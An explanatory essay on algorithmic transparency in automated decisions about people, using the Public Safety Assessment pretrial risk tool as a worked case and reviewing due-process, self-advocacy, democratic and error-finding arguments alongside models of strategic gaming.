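# Disclosing how algorithms decide, so that people can understand and audit automated decisions

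## What can be disclosed about an automated decision

Algorithmic transparency means disclosing that an organisation uses an algorithm in a decision, what goes into the algorithm, and how it turns inputs into results. The decisions at issue are about people, such as who gets a loan, a benefit, a visa, a transplant, or release from jail before trial. An *automated decision* is one that an algorithm makes or substantially shapes, so a judge who reads a risk score before ruling on bail may well be making one. The *deploying organisation* is the agency or company that uses the algorithm to decide, whether or not it built the algorithm. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about, who usually has no technical training.

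Transparency is different from accountability, though people often confuse them. Accountability means that the organisation has to answer for what its algorithm does. A lender could be transparent without being accountable if it published an unfair formula in full and kept using it. Outsiders can also press for accountability when nobody has disclosed anything. Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability*, a report by the journalism researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos, describes how reporters can reverse engineer an algorithm, working out its behaviour from its results for different inputs.

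An *individual explanation* is something else again: a statement to one affected person of how the organisation reached the result in that person's case. A lender can send out thousands of these and never show anybody the formula. US credit law has worked roughly this way since the 1970s, when lenders were taking up automated scoring. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as Congress amended it in 1976, entitles an applicant whom a lender turns down to the specific reasons. Under the regulation that implements the act, it is not enough for the lender to write that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. The notice has to name the principal reasons, such as a short time in the present job. (European data protection law has since added a right to an explanation, of disputed scope.)

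The phrase "algorithmic transparency" is much newer. Writers usually trace it to a 2016 article by Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska on algorithms in news production. Diakopoulos and Koliska discussed case studies with 50 people from the news media and universities, and sorted what a newsroom might disclose into four layers. Columbia Journalism Review later listed the layers for journalists: the data, the model that processes it, the inferences with their errors and uncertainty, and the interface where readers see the disclosure.

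### The layers of disclosure

For decisions about people, it helps to divide the layers more finely. The list below runs from the fact that an algorithm exists to what staff do with its result.

1. *Use.* The reader learns that there is an algorithm to ask about. An algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms an organisation or government uses with a description of each, serves this layer.
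2. *Inputs.* Affected people can check whether the facts on file about them are right, and anyone can object to a kind of fact.
3. *Rule and weights.* The reader can recompute a result, and can work out which change in the facts would have altered it.
4. *Training data*, the past cases from which the developers derived the rule. The reader can ask whether those cases resemble the ones the organisation now decides.
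5. *Measured error rates.* The reader learns how often the results turn out wrong, and for whom.
6. *Code.* A programmer can check that the software follows the published rule.
7. *Version history.* The reader can find out which rule applied on the day of a decision.
8. *Staff practice.* The reader learns whether the result settles the case, nudges it, or goes ignored.

*Replicable disclosure* gives an outsider enough detail to reproduce the algorithm's results. The inputs and weights are enough for a simple rule, but a large machine-learning model may also require the code and the trained model.

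Two standard formats exist for the more technical layers. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended uses and its measured performance, broken down by group. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which records who collected a dataset, how, from whom and for what purpose.

### Scoring a defendant by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is about as open as a tool of this kind gets, so it is a good test of the limits of openness. US courts use it when deciding whether to release people before trial. It estimates how likely a released person is to miss a court hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. A philanthropy, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures), paid for its development. In *Our Work*, its current publisher, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, calls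 it the most widely used pretrial assessment. Center for Effective Public Policy's *Smart Justice* (2025) reports that at least 35 California counties use it.

In *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the publisher asks courts to give the scores to the person charged, the defence, the prosecution and the judge. Its rules for sites, *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), also require every report to show the person's result on each of the nine factors. Without these results, defendants could not see what the assessor entered about them, and the public formula would be of little use to them.

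Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) prints the whole formula, with every factor and every point, in four pages. The example below uses an invented defendant, aged 24, whom police arrest for shoplifting. The defendant has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, which brought no jail time, and missed one court hearing last year. The right-hand side of each pair shows the same person, except that another charge was still pending at the time of the arrest.

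| Factor | Defendant | Failure-to-appear points | New-arrest points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 24 | – | 0 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | No / Yes | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
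| Missed hearing, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing, older | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 3 / 4 | 2 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Final result | | 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 | No flag / No flag |

Conversion tables turn the point totals into final scores from 1 to 6, where lower is better. Three and four failure-to-appear points both convert to a 4, so the pending charge doesn't change that score. The charge adds three points to the new-arrest total, more than any other single factor, and raises the defendant's score from 2 to 4. The violence flag requires four points.

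This is real power for a person with a pencil. Suppose the pending charge is a clerk's mistake, a case that the court had dismissed a month before the arrest. The defendant can spot the entry, redo the sum and show a lawyer exactly what the mistake cost. NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, a chart from the US association of criminal defence lawyers, sets out the same points, so the lawyer can do it too. (Staff, oddly enough, may not. The publisher forbids assessors to score by hand, to avoid human error.)

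Inputs are less clear-cut than they look in a table, though. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) gives about three pages to the pending-charge factor alone. A defendant who wants to dispute what counts as a pending charge needs the manual as well as the points.

### Whether the points predict anything

A reader can't tell from that arithmetic whether a missed hearing deserves two points, or whether a score of 4 means what the court takes it to mean. The reader needs the training data and the error rates to check this.

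A factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019), which an Arnold Ventures researcher reviewed, gives much of the information a datasheet would. The developers started with 1.5 million cases and used about 750,000, from nearly 300 jurisdictions, dated October 2001 to December 2011. They tried hundreds of factors. They set the points from odds ratios, rounded to make scoring easier. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome, such as missing court, for people with a given factor to the odds for otherwise similar people without it. All of the cases involved defendants whom courts had released at some point. This is hard to avoid, since a person in jail can't skip court, but it means the points are based on people whom judges of that decade were willing to release. A defendant reading this in 2026 could reasonably wonder how well the points fit, but couldn't find out alone.

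A validation study tests how well a score predicts by comparing scores with what people went on to do. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) did this for New Mexico in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*. Of people with a failure-to-appear score of 1, 90% made their court dates. The rate fell with each higher score, to 63.3% at 4 and 48.5% at 6. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome, such as a missed court date, had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.713 for court appearance, 0.678 for new arrests or charges, and only 0.584 for the violence flag. Of the 1,388 people who carried that flag, 87.3% had no new violent offence on record during the pretrial period. Anyone who sees the word "violence" on a report ought to know that figure, which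 the scoring points do not show.

The same study also found a possible problem with the PSA's weights, one that checking a score's arithmetic would not reveal. The researchers ranked the failure-to-appear factors by how much each helped two machine-learning models predict attendance. Missed hearings more than two years old ranked highest and recent ones near the bottom, yet the PSA gives up to four points for recent missed hearings and one for old ones. Such rankings are rough because overlapping factors can reduce each other's measured importance, so the result is a reason to re-examine the points but doesn't prove them wrong.

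Even Severson and colleagues lacked the data to test whether the PSA's predictive accuracy differed by race in these two districts. Bad jail records left them with 10,872 usable cases out of 53,268, and race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of those. The publisher states that the PSA predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups, and an earlier study in the state's Bernalillo County found no significant difference by race.

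### From a score to release conditions

The PSA does not use geography as a factor, as the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) pointed out when it set out the formula. Geography comes back in at the next step. Each county or city draws up its own grid, the release conditions matrix, which turns a pair of scores into a level of supervision. The published grids of Calaveras County Superior Court and Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix* and Tuolumne County (2024) in California, Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix* and City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* treat the invented defendant like this:

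| Place | Without the pending charge (scores 4 and 2) | With it (scores 4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Calaveras County | Level 1 of 3: court-date notices | Level 1 of 3: the same |
| Tuolumne County | Level 2 of 4: reminders, monthly record checks | Level 2 of 4: the same |
| Boone County | Level 2 of 3: check-ins at least twice a month | Level 2 of 3: the same |
| New Orleans | Level 2 of 5: one initial meeting, a monthly call | Level 4 of 5: two meetings and two calls a month |

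So the clerk's mistake makes no difference to the defendant in three of these places and a large difference in the fourth. The defendant can look up the cell, but judging whether it is sensible is much harder. According to the publisher's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a local team fills in every box, and at the start it does not know how people with a given score behave locally. Tuolumne County's grid uses national success rates until local figures are available. National and local rates can differ widely: nationally 47% of people with the worst new-arrest score stay arrest-free, while Boone County's grid gives 70%. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, in *What Is Risk Assessment*, concedes that there is "relatively little empirical guidance" on where to put cut-offs, and advises agencies to consider how many people they have the resources to supervise. The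 cut-off is therefore partly a budget decision, and a defendant who disputes it has no way to check it.

Public grids let outsiders see where a site departs from the publisher's advice. *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises sites to leave detention out of the grid and not to raise levels automatically for serious charges. The New Orleans sheet recommends a detention hearing at its top level. Tuolumne County lets staff move a person up one level because of the offence, though the increase is not automatic.

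The New Orleans sheet also has no date, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the city still uses those levels. A version history would show this. The PSA's points have been public for a decade and sites are not allowed to change them, but Kentucky uses a variant that adds labels such as "low" and "moderate", and the publisher plans research that could lead to revisions of the tool. A defendant who appeals after a revision would need the old table.

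Disclosing the code matters less for the PSA than for most systems because the rule is so short, but it still matters somewhat. Software such as the *PSA Scoring App* computes the scores, applies the local matrix and prepares the report. A defendant can use the published tables to catch a programming error in their own case, but finding an error that affects only, say, people with three violent convictions requires reading the code or running many test cases through it.

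*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge, who made the final decision, saw the PSA and the recommendation built on it in only some cases. In the interim data, the judge's choice between cash bail and release on a signature differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases without the PSA and about 25% with it. The judge's rate of wrong decisions, such as demanding cash from someone who would have returned to court anyway, did not change.

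Elsewhere, practice departed further from the published rules. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 people in a large southeastern county. The county's matrix did not include detention as an option, yet pretrial staff recommended it for 78% of them. Judges followed the staff recommendation in 53% of cases and released 61% of the people. Someone who had read the points, the validation and the matrix would still have had a poor idea of what was about to happen. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people working in pretrial systems across eight jurisdictions, also describes both pretrial officers and judges overriding the tool.

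### Who reads a disclosure, and what gets in the way

Different people need different information about an automated decision. Affected people need the inputs used in their case, the reasons for the result, and some idea of what they could contest. The public, including journalists and voters, needs to know which algorithms an agency uses and how well they work overall. Auditors and courts need records, data and sometimes code. An *outside audit* is a check of an algorithm by someone independent of the organisations that build or use it.

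An organisation can use *tiered disclosure*, giving affected people, the public, and auditors or courts different information about the same algorithm. Organisations often do this because they fear *gaming*, where people change an algorithm's inputs to get a better result without becoming better qualified for it. A bank might show its fraud rules to an auditor but not to its customers. Gaming is less of a concern with the PSA, because people can't change their age or, short of tampering with records, an old conviction.

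Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque: a company or state deliberately keeps it secret, most people lack the technical skill to read it, or it uses machine learning, which is hard to interpret because of how the models work and the scale at which they are useful. Publishing an algorithm ends the secrecy, but does little for people who can't read it unless someone explains it to them. For a model with millions of learned weights, there may be no rule that even an expert could read and explain.

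By these standards the PSA is hardly opaque. Its rule is public, applying it takes only simple addition, and it uses no machine-learning model. The defendant still could not determine whether the points are predictive or the cut-off is reasonable, because the evidence is in court and jail records that somebody has to collect, clean and share.

San Francisco, which also uses the PSA, had this problem in 2026. The contractor SF Pretrial carried out 8,134 assessments there in 2025. The sheriff's office checked 22 and put their accuracy at 98%. In its *Response to San Francisco Pretrials' (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026), San Francisco Superior Court objected that a sample of 22 has a margin of error of 20 to 21%. That is the worst case, and the margin would be much narrower near 98%, but 22 is still a small sample. The court also disputed the contractor's report that 94% of clients stayed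 out of trouble, which counted only new charges that reached arraignment and probation or parole violations. The court counted arrests instead and got 69.5%. The court was not neutral, since it had decided to move the work to the county probation department. Its figure also assumed that every client stayed under supervision until the case ended, because its case system did not record when each client's supervision stopped. It had asked the contractor for client records in April but did not have them by 9 June.

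## The arguments for disclosure and against relying on it

The PSA's formula is public because the foundation behind it chose to publish it. Many organisations would rather not publish theirs. Scholars have given four main arguments that they should disclose anyway. These arguments support disclosing different things to different people, so it matters which of them a reader accepts.

### Due process

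In the US, the constitutional guarantee of due process generally requires an agency to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something important, such as welfare benefits. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that automation can hollow out both protections. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A government agency owes a person notice of a decision against them, and a hearing at which to dispute it.
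2. A notice is of little use without the facts and rules behind the decision. A hearing is of little use if the hearing officer assumes that the computer is right.
3. Some automated systems keep no record of those facts and rules, and people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a fault. (Psychologists call this automation bias.)
4. So agencies must use systems that record the facts and rules behind each decision, give people reasons drawn from that record, and make hearing officers explain how far they relied on the computer.

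US agencies often have to publish a proposed general rule and take comments before adopting it. Citron also argues that programmers who translate a policy into code often change it without meaning to, and nobody gets to comment on the changed version. Citron therefore wants vendors to release their source code, and agencies to run it on hypothetical cases designed by independent policy experts.

The obvious difficulty is cost. US courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. The test weighs the person's interest, and the mistakes that extra procedure would prevent, against the burden on the government. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to work out why a benefits system refused a claimant $2,000 (both figures are invented). The claimant would probably lose under this test. But if the same faulty rule has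 denied 1,000 people $2,000 each, the expert's one report protects $2 million. Citron argues that the test handles this badly because it weighs a large fixed cost against the stakes in one case, even though thousands of people may benefit.

Constitutional due process binds governments but not private lenders. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extend the idea to scoring systems more broadly. They want regulators to test the systems, and individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a wrong score. This is a proposal for new safeguards, and a court could accept the original argument without accepting this one.

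### Self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose protagonist never learns the charge against him. The modern counterpart is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poor teachers. The city fired teachers partly on its results, and they could find nobody to tell them why.

Vredenburgh's central premise is that people have an important interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to find their way through a set of rules. It covers having a say in what the rules are, adjusting one's conduct to them, and contesting mistakes. Vredenburgh argues that when an institution has power over people who can't avoid it, its decisions are not fair or legitimate unless those people can do these things, which requires knowing the rules. Such institutions therefore owe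 people explanations, provided that the burden of giving them is tolerable.

People need to know a rule and the main reasons for it if they are to contest the rule or a result, and they need to know what someone generally has to do to satisfy it if they are to plan. Kyle Behm's case shows why the reasons matter. He applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal regulator. Most applicants told only this would have done nothing, because they wouldn't have known what the test was supposed to measure or whether it did so.

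An explanation that most people can follow may leave out what matters, but one with all the detail is useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve this, but it would be very expensive for the organisation. Vredenburgh instead proposes a high-level description of the rule, along with free expert help in using it.

Sometimes a high-level description is enough to reveal an algorithm's fault. Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, known as Robodebt, spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The scheme would treat the picker as earning $1,000 every fortnight, and could demand back benefits properly claimed during the fortnights without work. Anyone who hears about the averaging can see the fault without reading the code. Vredenburgh reports that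 publicity about the method let people correct such mistakes.

The self-advocacy argument therefore supports replicable disclosure only modestly, and its strength varies with the algorithm. For example, defendants can change very little of what the PSA counts, so its formula is much more useful to them for contesting a score than for improving one.

### Democratic control

Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) argued that secret scoring and ranking had come to govern much of people's lives, while the law protected the secrecy. On this view, a scoring or ranking method is a kind of public rule, and the public should be able to see it and argue about it.

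The philosopher Seth Lazar defends the claim more fully in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022). He argues that good results are not enough to justify power over other people. Those who hold it must also keep within limits the community has set, and the community must have authorised them to hold it. He adds that neither condition can be met unless the community can tell whether it is met. He concludes that people who exercise power through algorithms must be able to explain to a reasonably competent citizen which rules they apply, what evidence they use, whether they treat like cases alike, and who is responsible.

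Lazar illustrates the second premise with a town that deputises 1,000 litter constables by a secret computer lottery and keeps no record of the draw. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter. The constable really was deputised but can't prove it, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

This is the most doubtful step, because many people would say that a secret agency that treated everyone equally had acted fairly, even if nobody could confirm it. Lazar replies that equality depends partly on how people understand their relations with one another, so someone who can't tell whether officials treat them as an equal doesn't enjoy equality. Readers who find this too strong can still support most of the argument with a weaker premise, that a community can't rein in abuses it has no way of detecting.

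The duty Lazar describes is owed mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the affected person. An organisation need not explain every decision, as long as it could on request. It can sometimes explain itself to elected representatives behind closed doors, as an army might. Lazar uses this point to answer the worry about gaming, since representatives have no score to improve. But this also means the democratic argument can support tiered disclosure without general publication. The argument is also weaker outside government. Lazar applies it with nearly full force to platforms that enforce copyright law on the public's behalf, but with less force to companies that merely trade with the public's permission.

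### Error-finding

The last argument is about accuracy. Developers make mistakes that their own checks miss. Publishing a method lets outsiders examine it, including people who know things the developers don't. If some of these outsiders report mistakes and the organisation fixes them, published methods should end up more accurate than secret ones. Programmers have long made the same case for open-source software, with the slogan "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

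Citron gives abundant evidence that developers make mistakes. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in no law. Another denied it to pregnant women. Staff reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, yet hundreds of thousands of wrong ones still got through. Some staff typed in false data to get round the errors.

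The Colorado case gives less support to the rest of the argument. *The Denver Post* reported in May 2005 that the system was failing cancer patients, but the state didn't correct the rule until March 2007, so patients waited nearly two years even after the mistake was public. The case can't show whether outsiders reading the code would have caught the faults sooner, because they had no chance to read it. When Citron requested the system's decision tables under open-records law, she received only the corrections. The case does show that testing is a cheaper alternative to publication. The contractor hadn't tested the system properly, and Colorado launched it statewide after a 20-day pilot in a few counties. Decent testing would surely have caught many of the 900 faulty rules without outside review.

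### Seeing a system and controlling it

*Seeing without knowing*, an article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, challenges the assumption, common in arguments for disclosure, that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of the transparency ideal. An organisation can bury important facts among unimportant ones. A system may change after the disclosure. People may learn what an organisation is doing to them but have no power to stop it. Expecting individuals to inspect systems themselves also puts the work on those with the least time for it.

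*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines transparency relative to an audience and a purpose. The information must be relevant, accessible and understandable to that audience, and sufficient for what they want to do. By this definition, the PSA's points are transparent to a defendant checking a score, but not to one asking whether the score predicts anything.

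Few defenders of disclosure think it is sufficient for control, so this objection refutes few of them. Vredenburgh says that an explanation can't overturn a refusal of benefits without an appeals process, but that an appeals process is no use to people who can't tell whether they should appeal. It is still disputed whether disclosure is worth having without the other things that control requires. For two years in Colorado, it was of little use for finding errors.

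Another criticism is that disclosure can make decisions worse. Nguyen points out in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts often see what other people can't, and that they lose the use of much of their expertise if they must act only on principles they can make explicit to the public. Nguyen also grants that experts whom nobody can follow are free to cheat or act on their own biases. The worry about lost expertise seems to apply more to staff than to algorithms. A scoring formula is already explicit, so publishing it takes away no tacit skill. But a pretrial officer who has to write down a publicly acceptable reason for every departure from the formula may well stop departing from it, even when the officer is right.

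### When nobody reads the notice

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broadest attack on compulsory disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a book about its record in areas such as consumer contracts, loans and medical consent. They argue that such rules work only if lawmakers pick the right information, organisations convey it, and people notice it, read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Some people drop out at each step, so a notice may help few of them. In an invented but plausible case, if 40% of people open a notice, half of those read it, half of the readers understand it and half of those act on it, the notice helps 5% of its audience. Shortening a notice helps less than one might hope, because the subject is often complicated and each notice competes with all the others a person receives. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that lawmakers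 should mostly give up on compulsory disclosure.

Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, describe similar problems with privacy notices. Some people accept terms they don't understand because they have no alternative, and others wrongly believe the notice gives them control. Too much disclosure can also overload people and lower their trust in a system.

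It isn't clear how far this criticism applies to automated decisions. Someone who has just lost their benefits has much more reason to read the decision letter than someone installing an app has to read the terms. Many of the disclosures that Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise are also meant to help people choose, but defendants don't choose their risk scores. The criticism is therefore stronger against general publication as a way of informing affected people than against an individual explanation sent with a refusal.

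It still has some force there, because motivation doesn't supply understanding. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received denials for "failure to cooperate". The state senator Vi Simpson, whom Vredenburgh quotes, said that recipients didn't know what this meant. Once they would have phoned a caseworker, who could tell them which paper or signature was missing. After automation they had nobody to call. (Experiments on comprehension bear on the point as well.)

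### Letting other people do the reading

Defenders of disclosure reply, with good reason, that most people never need to read the disclosures. Journalists, lawyers and researchers read them on the public's behalf, much as analysts read company accounts that most shareholders never open.

The reply applies best to finding errors. A flaw in a published rule is the same for everyone, so one careful reader may be enough to find it. If 200 people search independently and each has a 1% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that at least one will is about 87%. Some outside audits of disclosed algorithms work this way. But there is no guarantee that 200 people, or even one, will examine a small county's benefits code, or that the county will act on what they find.

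It also preserves most of the democratic argument. Lazar requires only that a reasonably competent citizen *could* follow the explanation, and allows representatives to receive it where secrecy is necessary. Journalists and researchers can then do much of the checking, though voters or their representatives still have to act on the findings.

For due process, public scrutiny of the formula, however expert, can't replace notice to the person. In the earlier invented example, a defendant's score rose because of a pending charge that a court had already dismissed. The rule and the arithmetic were correct, and no journalist would know about the dismissal. Only the defendant is likely to notice the mistake, and only after seeing the entry. A lawyer can read the scoring tables on a client's behalf, but the defendant would need a lawyer working on this particular case.

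The appeal to experts partly works for self-advocacy. Experts can speak for many people at once when an agency asks for comments on a proposed rule. But planning and contesting are personal, so Vredenburgh requires the institution to provide a free expert, as with caseworkers or legal aid. When a decision allocates benefits and any one refusal matters less, the expert could be an AI system that answers questions. Advisers who see hundreds of cases can also notice patterns that no single client could, and so catch faults in the rule as well as in individual files. But providing experts costs far more than publishing a formula and relying on newspapers to examine it, so this reply rescues self-advocacy only if somebody funds them.

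### Duties that an explanation can't discharge

If a lender told an applicant, truthfully and in full, that it refused the loan because the applicant's surname begins with Q, the applicant would still have strong grounds to complain.

Examples like this fit the argument in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) that the moral problem with opaque systems goes beyond transparency and explanation. They argue that decision-makers have *duties of consideration* towards the people they decide about, covering both what the decision-makers know and how they act on it. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. If a benefits officer follows a score without being able to tell whether it reflects things that matter, the officer arguably hasn't considered the claimant properly, whatever the letter says afterwards. Journalists and researchers can't fix this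 by reading the formula, because the duty belongs to the person deciding.

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue that explanations for affected people should justify the decision, whereas current explanations mostly describe how the system works. Vredenburgh similarly demands the reasons behind a rule. A justification would at least expose the lender who dislikes Q.

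It would do so only if the stated reasons were the real ones, and convincing reasons have become very easy to produce. Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) asks whether AI should make official justifications this easy. When an official had to write the reasons by hand, the letter was some evidence that a person had thought about the case, but a fluent letter from a language model is not. *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron's later article with Ryan Calo, argues that agencies should adopt a tool only when it strengthens the foundations of their legitimacy, which no amount of disclosure could ensure by itself.

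Other philosophers doubt that there is a right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there isn't one. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor argues that the explanations people want may be hard or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. This would work for some of the PSA's problems. Without explaining any individual decision, a validation study can show that a violence flag is usually wrong. But someone would still have to disclose the outcomes, and because outcomes are facts about groups, a defendant couldn't learn from them that a clerk had entered the wrong charge.

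### Whether human deciders face the same test

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues objected that calls for explainable algorithms often impose a double standard, because human decision-makers are opaque too. People are often mistaken about their own motives. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's good suit and then sincerely cite the applicant's income. Judges are expected to give ordinary reasons for their decisions, not a record of their brain activity, yet some proposals would have algorithms reveal their inner workings. A House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in certain safety-critical fields, even if it was somewhat less accurate. Such a rule could keep a more accurate but more opaque tool out of the places where it would do the most good. Zerilli and colleagues favour some right to explanation, but they object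 to asking algorithms for more detail than human reasons give.

Lazar answers that the explanations he has in mind are not about anybody's inner workings. A welfare office can say which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who had the authority to decide, without examining the caseworker's psychology. An organisation that uses an algorithm can answer the same questions. Vredenburgh likewise objects to opaque bureaucracies just as much as opaque software, and she thinks explanations of algorithms may well take fewer resources to produce.

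Some philosophers defend treating automated decisions differently from human ones. People often try to live up to the reasons they give, so a judge's stated reasons can shape later rulings even if they explained the first one poorly. An automated explanation has no such effect on the system it describes. A simpler argument is that automated systems can do harm on a larger scale. One judge's prejudice does its harm in one courtroom, but Lazar notes that a company selling a risk score can affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by changing its definition of fairness.

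The remaining concern is that disclosure can reduce accuracy. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand, and it is fair to ask why a benefits claimant should choose differently. Lazar argues that the patient's choice is sensible because trials have measured how well the drug works, the patient has good reason to trust the doctor, and both want the same result. A claimant facing an agency under orders to cut spending may lack all three assurances.

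The double-standard objection counts against putting code or thousands of learned weights into every refusal letter, which would help almost no one. It has much less force against publishing error rates. An auditor can run an algorithm on 10,000 invented applicants who differ only in age, but can't test a loan officer that way. It is reasonable to hold algorithms to a higher standard on this point because they can meet it.

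## Mathematical models of gaming and of verification

Even an organisation persuaded by the arguments for disclosure could worry that publishing its rule would make the rule useless. If a lender announces that it counts credit cards, people may open more of them, and the count will no longer help the lender predict who is likely to repay. Economists call this Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Mathematical models can show how much damage gaming does under stated assumptions, and what the lender could do about it. Cryptography addresses a different worry, that an organisation may not be using the rule it disclosed.

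### How people respond to a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model of gaming. It starts with a school that wants to admit children who will do well. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so the school could count books. But if parents find out, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

The model is a game in which the organisation first publishes a rule *f*, which approves or refuses people according to their features *x*, such as the number of books they own. Each person then changes *x* to the *x′* that maximises *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*), where *c* is the cost of the change. So people game the rule if approval is worth more to them than the cost of the cheapest change that would get it. The organisation wants its decisions to match what people deserved on their original features.

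Suppose a lender scores applicants, and those with a true score of 10 or more deserve a loan. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and each faked point costs 0.3. (In the original model approval is worth 2, because a refusal counts as −1, but the reasoning is the same.) An applicant can afford to fake up to 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33 points. If the lender publishes a threshold of 10, everyone with a true score above 6.67 will fake their way to it. The lender can fix this by raising the threshold to 13.33:

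| True score | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 13.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 8 | Approval, at a cost of 0.60 | Refusal |
| 10 | Approval, free | Approval, at a cost of 1.00 |
| 12 | Approval, free | Approval, at a cost of 0.40 |
| 14 | Approval, free | Approval, free |

The higher threshold sorts people correctly again, but many qualified people have to fake points too. Someone with a true score of 10 must spend almost as much on faking points as the loan is worth to them, and someone with the same score who won't fake points gets no loan. Smitha Milli and colleagues later named this cost to qualified people the *social burden*.

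The fix also depends on everyone paying the same price per point. Suppose some applicants have a better accountant and pay only 0.15 per point. They can afford 6.67 points, so a threshold of 13.33 approves any of them with a true score of at least 6.67. Raising the threshold to 16.67 would stop this, but it would also shut out everyone paying the ordinary price whose true score is below 13.33, so no single threshold sorts both groups correctly.

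With many features instead of one score, finding the best rule becomes a hard computing problem. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where each set of features has a price that doesn't depend on how a person arrived at it. For costs in general, they prove that no efficient method can get close to the best rule unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally best rule, one that no small change improves, can't be found efficiently in general unless P equals PLS, the class of problems that ask for such local optima. These are worst-case results, though, and a lender may do well enough with an imperfect rule. On data about spam from a Brazilian social network, the method of Hardt and colleagues outperformed a standard classifier even when there was only a little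 gaming and their estimate of its cost was somewhat wrong.

### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Hardt and colleagues doubted that keeping the rule secret was a safe alternative, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. In Germany, for example, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit score.

So people may also game a secret rule, but with worse information. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models a lender whose rule already accounts for gaming, like the threshold of 13.33, but who keeps it private. Applicants estimate the rule from the results of people they know. The *price of opacity* is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their estimates, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, the lender would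 make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

Even a close estimate of the threshold can leave many qualified applicants without loans. Suppose applicants all believe that the threshold is 13.2 when it is really 13.33. Everyone with a true score between about 9.87 and 13.2 fakes just enough points to reach 13.2, and the lender refuses them all. Those between 13.2 and 13.33 think they are safe, do nothing, and are refused too, so every qualified person with a true score below 13.33 is denied a loan. If applicants had instead overestimated the threshold at 13.5, only people with true scores between 10 and 10.17 would have lost out, by wrongly concluding that it wasn't worth trying. The example is extreme, because cautious applicants would aim a little high.

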